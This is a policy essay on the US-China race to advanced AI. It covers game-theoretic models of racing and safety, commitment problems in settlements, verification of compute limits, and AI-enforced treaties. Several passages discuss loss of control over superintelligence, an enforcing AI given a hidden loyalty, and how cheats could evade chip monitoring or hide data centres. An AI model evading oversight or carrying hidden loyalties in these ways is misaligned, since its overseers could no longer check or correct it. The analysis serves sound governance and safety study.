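While its deterrent still works, China could sabotage the American project or steal its research, as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project. It might even attack openly, hoping the war would stay limited. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but its recent nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on that promise. Katzke and Futerman describe a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the states that were behind regularly resorted to military action. Rendall and colleagues add that a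 race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

In a race, poor security therefore lets rivals copy the leader's work and keep up, while good security leaves them behind and gives them more reason to attack. The leader could avoid both problems only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far it had got, or thought they could still win. Katzke and Futerman consider the first two unlikely, and the third means that the race is close.

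Governments may be less willing to attack a rival that is pulling ahead than is sometimes predicted. The United States didn't bomb the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, and in 1969 the Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites but held back. Governments that aren't sure a rival is about to become unbeatable may prefer to live with that risk rather than start a war now. But their hesitation helps the leading state only if it can get far enough ahead, and a lead of a few months may not be enough.

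The United States might therefore reach AGI first and still have to share power. Suppose a race has a 40% chance of ending with neither country dominant and each holding half the future, a 30% chance of total American victory and a 10% chance of total Chinese victory. With linear value, racing is then worth 0.50 to Americans instead of 0.60, barely more than the 0.475 they would get from an equal settlement.

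### What enmity and information do to safety

The remaining 20% in that example is the chance of catastrophe, and several models examine how competition might change it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between development teams, which could be companies or national projects. Each team has an ability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of care between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's care level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

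A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams with a maximum ability of 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
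| Only their own ability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% |

In the model, lower enmity always makes the race safer or leaves the danger unchanged. The teams are safest when they don't know how strong they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. If this is true of states, learning exactly how close they are could make them more reckless. But the model leaves out agreements, and real governments could use the same information to check that a rival was keeping its promises.

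Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states that gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. At every stage, each state can wait or deploy what it has. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. If a state learns enough before anyone deploys successfully, it can use the technology safely.

In this model, a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is far behind gives up, and a state that has caught up can take more care. The most dangerous rival is one that is behind, hates the leader, and is capable enough to have a chance of winning if it cuts corners on safety. China would resemble this rival if it is several months behind, has strong laboratories and expects American dominance to be permanent. Either helping it catch up or pushing it much further behind might reduce the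 risk, so the model supports neither side of the argument over chip controls. Stafford and colleagues warn against simply adjusting the gap and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

The model also shows how safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version if each deployment carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, neither state deploys it until it knows how to do so safely. Research that lowered the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely. With high enmity this is less of a problem, because states would be deploying dangerous versions anyway.

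Both models assume that losing to a rival is no worse than a shared disaster, so they don't cover people who would rather see humanity die out than live under the rival's permanent rule. Such people would presumably take even greater risks.

### Racing for something that is expected to do harm

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

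Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe caused by one firm would harm everyone, including firms that stayed out of the race, so a firm may as well compete and hope to win. This reasoning could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and call for regulation while spending billions on building it.

We should be careful about applying this model to states. In the model, a government can sometimes help by merging its companies, limiting their spending or building a safer public alternative, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. States can also attack each other, which firms in the model can't. The model's results are more optimistic when there are few competitors, and here there are only two states, but each contains many companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*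 (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. A race between two countries can therefore have many of the dangers of a crowded market.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, finds a similar result for two sovereign states. Let π be the chance that AGI is safe, V its value to the winner, D the harm from a disaster and I the cost of building it. If the winner takes everything, a state's choice between deploying first and letting its rival do so is:

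- Leading: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Following: −(1 − π)D

The expected harm from a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is better. Suppose π is 0.8, V is 10, D is 100 and I is 1. Leading is then worth −13 and following −20. Both states would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed AGI. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the suicide region.

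A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to lead. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. Following is then worth −30. Leading would be worth −21 even if AGI had no value to the winner, so the state would build an AGI it had no use for to stop its rival from building a more dangerous one. Each side can think this way about the other, in which case fear of a disaster makes both go faster when it ought to make them more cautious.

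Sharing the prize removes the incentive to deploy first. If π is 0.8 for both states and each gets half of V whoever deploys first, leading is worth −17 and following −16. A settlement that gave both states a secure share could therefore make them more careful even if it didn't limit AI development directly.

Tan concludes that voluntary agreements to pause would probably fail because they leave these payoffs unchanged. But his comparison assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy. If both hold back in the first example, each gets 0, while a state that broke the agreement would get −13, so neither would have a reason to cheat if it trusted the other to wait. With a large enough prize, a state might break the pause even if it believed its rival would keep it. If V were 50, for example, deploying first would be worth 19.

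### The Manhattan Trap

This difference between a race nobody can avoid and one that trust could prevent is central to Katzke and Futerman's argument. They take the beliefs that make racing seem necessary and ask what else those beliefs imply, without trying to show that superintelligence is coming soon or that it would be hard to control. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

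If winning the race means building a system that can defeat every army, rivals will see the project as a threat to their existence and may go to war to stop it. Such a system would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very fast to get that far ahead, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Whoever commanded it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and could use that advantage to end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

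To win anything worth having, a country would have to get past all three dangers. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each one, given that it had got past the earlier ones, its chance of getting past all three would be about 51%. Even if the United States were certain to finish first, it would need about an 84% chance of getting past each danger to have the 60% chance of winning that the earlier calculations assumed. Nobody knows the real figures, but people can easily be too optimistic if they consider the dangers one at a time.

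One way to escape the trap is to reject its first assumption and expect superintelligence to be powerful but not decisive. War and loss of control may then seem less likely, but there is also less reason to race, because a rival that got there first couldn't dominate either. A state might still want a lead for commercial reasons or as bargaining power. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but say that seeking a general technological advantage doesn't have to mean racing to superintelligence.

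Another reply is that a dangerous race may still be the best choice. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it, which the United States considers equally bad. A government that cared only about survival would build it. The trap shows that racing is dangerous, but that is a reason not to race only if holding back is less dangerous.

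They answer that both countries could hold back. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but would rather race than be the only one holding back. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too.

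That low threshold depends on the figure of 2 for a country that races alone. If racing alone were worth 12, a country would do better by racing whatever its rival did, so trust wouldn't help. Katzke and Futerman chose a low figure because they think war, loss of control and tyranny would ruin most victories. A government that thinks it can avoid those dangers will choose a higher figure. The two sides can agree about how states reason and still disagree about whether to race, because one of them expects a victory to go well.

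### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Supporters of dominance reply that the leader can avoid the worst danger by getting far enough ahead to slow down. The models give this some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all competitors know each other's abilities, the leader's level of care equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of working safely. Halving enmity raises that chance to 60%, as would doubling the lead.

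Tan also finds that a state can stop rushing if it can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy AGI for a long time. But a rival that learns that the leader is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system of its own in desperation. A lead long enough for careful safety work may also persuade the rival that it must attack. The safest lead would be one that the rival couldn't close but didn't fear, and the United States would find it hard to convince China that it had such a lead.

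A state that is ahead also has to choose to use its lead for safety, and the historical evidence that leading states do this is mixed. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Others later found flaws in his calculations, but Stafford and colleagues report that some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. The United States went ahead with the test even though Germany, whose bomb project it had feared, had surrendered two months earlier. It was, however, still at war with Japan. In the 1950s, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, Eisenhower gave commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded, knowing that this made an accidental war more likely.

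AI companies have a mixed record too. In 2024, when OpenAI was widely considered the leading AI company, it disbanded its team for controlling superintelligent AI after the team's two leaders resigned. Tan mentions several safety researchers who left leading companies that year, complaining that commercial deadlines came before safety. Anthropic, however, let the makers of Firefox use Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws, which is one way to use a lead to improve safety. But a company gives up much less by spending a month fixing other people's software than by stopping its own research for a year.

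A country's leading company may also be unable to use the national lead to take more care. Suppose, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that the best American company is 0.1 ahead of the second-best American company and 0.5 ahead of the best Chinese one. With enmity at 1, the leader's AI has only a 10% chance of working safely, because its nearest rival limits how careful it can be. If the American companies acted as one, the chance would be 50%. Enmity is probably lower between two American companies than between two countries, which would make the race safer, but the companies still compete for customers and investors.

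Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors slow down too, which can leave them all better off. A promise in a press release is unlikely to be enough when billions of dollars depend on it. The American government could make such promises credible by setting the same limits for every company, as Amodei's proposed law would. Without such limits, the United States could be a year ahead of China while its own companies were only weeks apart, and any company that used that year to slow down would risk being overtaken by the others.

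## Whether a settlement would hold

Congress could pass a law to make American companies keep a promise to slow down, but no court or police force can make two governments keep a promise to each other. A deal that both sides prefer to racing can therefore fail because one of them can't credibly promise to keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It is one of three reasons Fearon gives why rational states fight when both would be better off with a bargain. The other two are private information and indivisible stakes.

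### Why good deals fail

Secrecy about strength can ruin a bargain, for example by leading both countries to expect to win the race. Inspections would reveal some of those secrets, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that better information doesn't always bring peace. In the 1930s Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, but as it became surer, it decided it would rather fight than satisfy him. American inspectors might likewise find that China was planning what Washington feared, or Chinese inspectors might find the same about the United States.

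Indivisible stakes can prevent a settlement, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, because states usually bargain over many things at once and can compensate each other. Rivals could easily divide the galaxies, but not a decisive advantage, since two countries can't each be able to impose terms on the other. They could agree that neither would have one, but each would have to trust the other to keep that promise. Powell argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are generally problems of trust like this one.

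Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Traders often behave honestly because they want to do business again, but a gunslinger who kills his rival doesn't have to worry about retaliation. The same would be true of a country that gained a decisive advantage by cheating on a settlement.

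Fearon thinks commitment problems more often cause preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows too strong. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way. The declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. China could sabotage an American AGI project for this reason. The United States would have the same fear if a pause let China catch up and China's factories then gave it the lead.

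### How a sudden shift in power breaks a promise

Powell works out how large a shift in power has to be to make a deal impossible. Suppose two countries are equally strong, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize. In the AI case, this could represent a race with a 20% chance of catastrophe. One country expects its chance of winning to fall from 50% to 20% next year and stay there. If it fights now, it can expect 0.40 of the prize (0.5 × 0.8). Next year its rival could get 0.64 by fighting (0.8 × 0.8) and wouldn't settle for less, so the declining country could keep at most 0.36 and does better by fighting now.

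The rival would promise the other state 0.45 to prevent this, but would have no reason to keep the promise a year later. Even if the rival handed over everything for the first year, that would do little to make up for the other state's permanent loss.

If the declining country's chance of winning fell only to 30%, it could keep as much as 0.44, and peace would be possible. For patient states with linear value, a deal fails when D is greater than d/(1 − d), where D is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the fraction that fighting destroys. When d is 0.2, a deal fails if the chance falls by more than 25 percentage points. Automated research could plausibly cause such a fall within a year.

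Concave value also helps a settlement hold. If the value of resources to each country is the square root of its share, a rival with a 64% chance of getting everything should accept a guaranteed 41%. The declining country could then keep 59%, worth 0.77 to it (where having everything is worth 1), and would have no reason to fight. But 59% is the most it could hope for, and a rival strong enough to dictate terms would leave it much less.

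Greater danger also makes a deal easier to keep, because both sides lose more by fighting. Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. This incentive lasts only as long as the danger. A country that already had a safe superintelligence and a decisive advantage could take everything while losing little, whatever it had promised.

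Countries also bargain over things that make them stronger, such as the Golan Heights. Chips are similar. If the United States relaxes its controls this year, China will bargain from a stronger position next year. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which a series of concessions doesn't lead to war as long as each one shifts power only slightly. War becomes a danger when a small concession causes a large shift in power, as when a mountain pass changes hands. The United States might therefore safely relax chip controls in stages, as long as no stage gives China enough computing power to automate its research.

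### How much a lead could be used to take

The commitment problem matters less if the stronger country can't do much with its strength. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, offers several views on this. In his chapter, Fearon doubts that AGI could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, because to disarm China, an American AGI would have to get thousands of uncertain steps right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win even if it is weaker.

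If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack before the United States gets ahead. But North Korea is also poor, and nuclear weapons protect what a country already has without giving it a share of anything new. If the United States used its machines to claim most of the solar system, China could threaten nuclear war to get a share, but Washington might not believe the threat. Fearon also isn't sure what anyone could do about an AGI able to brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

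In another chapter, Karl Mueller shares the worry that even an unfounded fear of being disarmed could start a war. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He also thinks rewards for restraint work best when they last only as long as the other side behaves well. By that standard, yearly access to American AI services would be a better reward for China than a single large shipment of chips.

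Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when rivals can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer than slowing down. Miles Brundage disagrees, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. An agreement to slow down would answer Kreps's worry only if it also let each side see what the other was doing.

### What inspectors would have to check

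In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look alike and are used throughout the economy, so an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating also sees valuable secrets. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, learns little about a country's other weapons by visiting a power plant. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks or separate hardware. This might help limit weapons, but it wouldn't stop a company from automating its research on civilian machines.

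Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful that inspectors could check compliance without learning secrets. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work was what the operator claimed and that the rules allowed it. They would also have to look for undeclared work in known data centres, and for hidden data centres. One weak check can undermine all the others, because a cheat will exploit it.

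New chips are the easiest thing to track. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million would remain unaccounted for even after more work.

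Satellites can find the largest data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program recognised every site that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 of these chips has cooling equipment like a supermarket's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one with 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

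These sites are larger than a developer would need to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty. If each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the limit in three days, 1,000 in a month and 100 in under ten months. Inspectors therefore can't enforce such a low limit with satellites and would have to track chips instead. A developer could also exceed the limit by spreading training across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that this could work, though stricter registration rules would make it much harder.

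Inspectors also have to know what registered chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that they would look for large training runs because nobody understands the dangers well enough to ban dangerous AI directly. Several methods could help:

- Security features in the chips could record their work. This is fast, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that it requires trust in the chipmaker, and Beijing is unlikely to trust Nvidia.
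- Devices on the cables could record data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that both sides could trust, but it doesn't determine whether the recorded work is allowed.
- Sensors could compare a chip's use of electricity with its declared work, an approach that *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies on an Nvidia H200. A cheat might try to disguise training as ordinary use.
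- Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on a computer they trust. This is fairly cheap but can miss violations outside the sample.
- Cryptographic proofs could show that a computation was done as claimed without anyone having to trust the hardware, but they are expensive.

Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the chip features and attached devices until researchers have improved and tested these tools much more. MIRI's draft proposes a cruder solution, switching off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Scher and colleagues would also let inspectors slow the connections between chips, which makes it easier to tell a large training run from ordinary use of an existing model.

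Research is the hardest thing to check, because a new idea needs no data centre and many experiments are small. Inspectors could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and spies could look for evidence of secret work. These methods need little new technology, but they work best when many people know about the cheating, and fewer people will know as AI takes over research.

Better algorithms could undermine MIRI's limits on computing power within a few years. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. MIRI's draft lets anyone train models freely below 10²² operations. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would reach that threshold in about four years at the slowest estimated rate, or about 14 months at the fastest. Developers can also improve existing models by fine-tuning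 them, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to watch the most advanced AI while the world prepares defences against what will later become easy to build, and don't expect it to prevent violations indefinitely.

### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

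A settlement can survive imperfect inspections if cheating isn't worth the risk. Suppose a state gets half the future under a settlement, with a 5% risk of catastrophe. If it cheats undetected, it has an 80% chance of winning everything. If inspectors catch it, the race resumes and that chance falls to 40%. If value is proportional to the state's share of the future, the settlement is worth 0.475 on a scale where winning everything is worth 1, so the state will cheat unless it thinks there is at least an 81% chance of getting caught. If value rises with the square root of its share, the settlement is worth 0.67, and a 32% chance of getting caught is enough to deter it.

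Negotiators can also make cheating less useful. If successful cheating gave the state only a 50% chance of winning, the square-root state would never cheat, and a 25% chance of detection would deter the linear one. Vaynman and Volpe similarly say in a footnote that agreements are possible only if a secret lead would be small and short. A small lead in AGI could become decisive, which is a reason to want a treaty but would also make cheating very tempting.

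### Germ laboratories and missile factories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how much a settlement depends on what inspectors can see. It banned germ weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the cause remained in dispute until Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in 1992.

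The United States ended its germ weapons programme in 1969, but some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States couldn't prove that it had kept its promise.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched. American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors were stationed at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray the containers leaving the factory. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in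 2019.

Inspectors can find a large data centre, station people there and look for ways to tell permitted work from forbidden work, as they could at the Votkinsk factory. But AI research, like germ research, can be hidden in a small civilian laboratory. A treaty that limited only large data centres could therefore copy much of the INF Treaty, while one that also banned research would have some of the weaknesses of the 1972 convention. Cheating on AI might also be far more dangerous than Soviet cheating on germ weapons, which the United States survived for years partly because those weapons never gave Moscow a decisive advantage.

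### Whether AI could make promises credible

AI might help inspectors check a rival's work without learning its secrets. The two governments could put an AI inspector in a sealed computer, let it examine a company's models and code, and allow it to report only whether it found a violation. They could then erase the AI, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents could run such tests on secure computers that release very little information.

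Hardware could also enforce an agreement by blocking forbidden work. Baker and colleagues warn that whoever controlled the mechanism might abuse it, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

A more ambitious idea is to build every powerful AI in both countries to refuse orders to break the treaty. A government that pulled ahead then couldn't easily use its lead to dictate new terms. This would address Powell's problem, because the stronger country would have given up the ability to break its promise. But it could also entrench a bad treaty or two bad governments, much as MacAskill describes a regime using AGI to enforce its constitution forever.

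If an AI enforced the treaty, each side would need to know that the other hadn't given it a secret loyalty, and nobody can yet inspect a model's goals reliably. Countries that signed the treaty because they didn't know how to control advanced AI would also be foolish to trust advanced AI to enforce it. A government that could switch off the AI could still break its promise, but if nobody could switch it off, nobody could correct a mistake. Requiring both governments to agree to a shutdown might solve this, unless one of them could seize the machines.

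The two countries most need a credible promise while one of them is pulling ahead, which may be before anyone can build an AI that both trust. In the near term, AI is likely to be more useful for checking compliance than for enforcing it. Even a flawed system could help, as long as people checked its reports and it had no power to act on them.

### What a partial deal could achieve

If the two countries can't verify everything, they can still make agreements under which cheating would do little harm. They could limit only the largest data centres, which are hard to hide. A country that cheated could keep working at smaller sites, but it would have trouble building a large secret lead in computing power. The limit would be less useful against a breakthrough that needed few chips.

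Narrower promises are also easier to check. Baker and colleagues point out that if a company only has to prove how it used its chips, inspectors may not have to search for hidden data centres. A deal could require companies to show that a model had passed safety tests before they released it. Such a deal could make the models that millions of people use safer, though it wouldn't reveal a secret model.

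The governments could agree in advance how to respond to suspicious evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with questions, then closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of the suspected data centre and limited penalties. Without such steps, a government that found unexplained chips might think it had to choose between ignoring them and sabotaging the project.

Each country should also keep enough chips, researchers and weapons to protect itself if the deal fails. It should give up only what it could recover before the other side gained a decisive lead. This would rule out the strictest limits at first, but a breakdown would then return both countries to something like today's race instead of letting the one that cheated win. Both countries would have to renegotiate the limits every year or two as better algorithms made smaller data centres dangerous, and whichever had become stronger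 could demand more each time.
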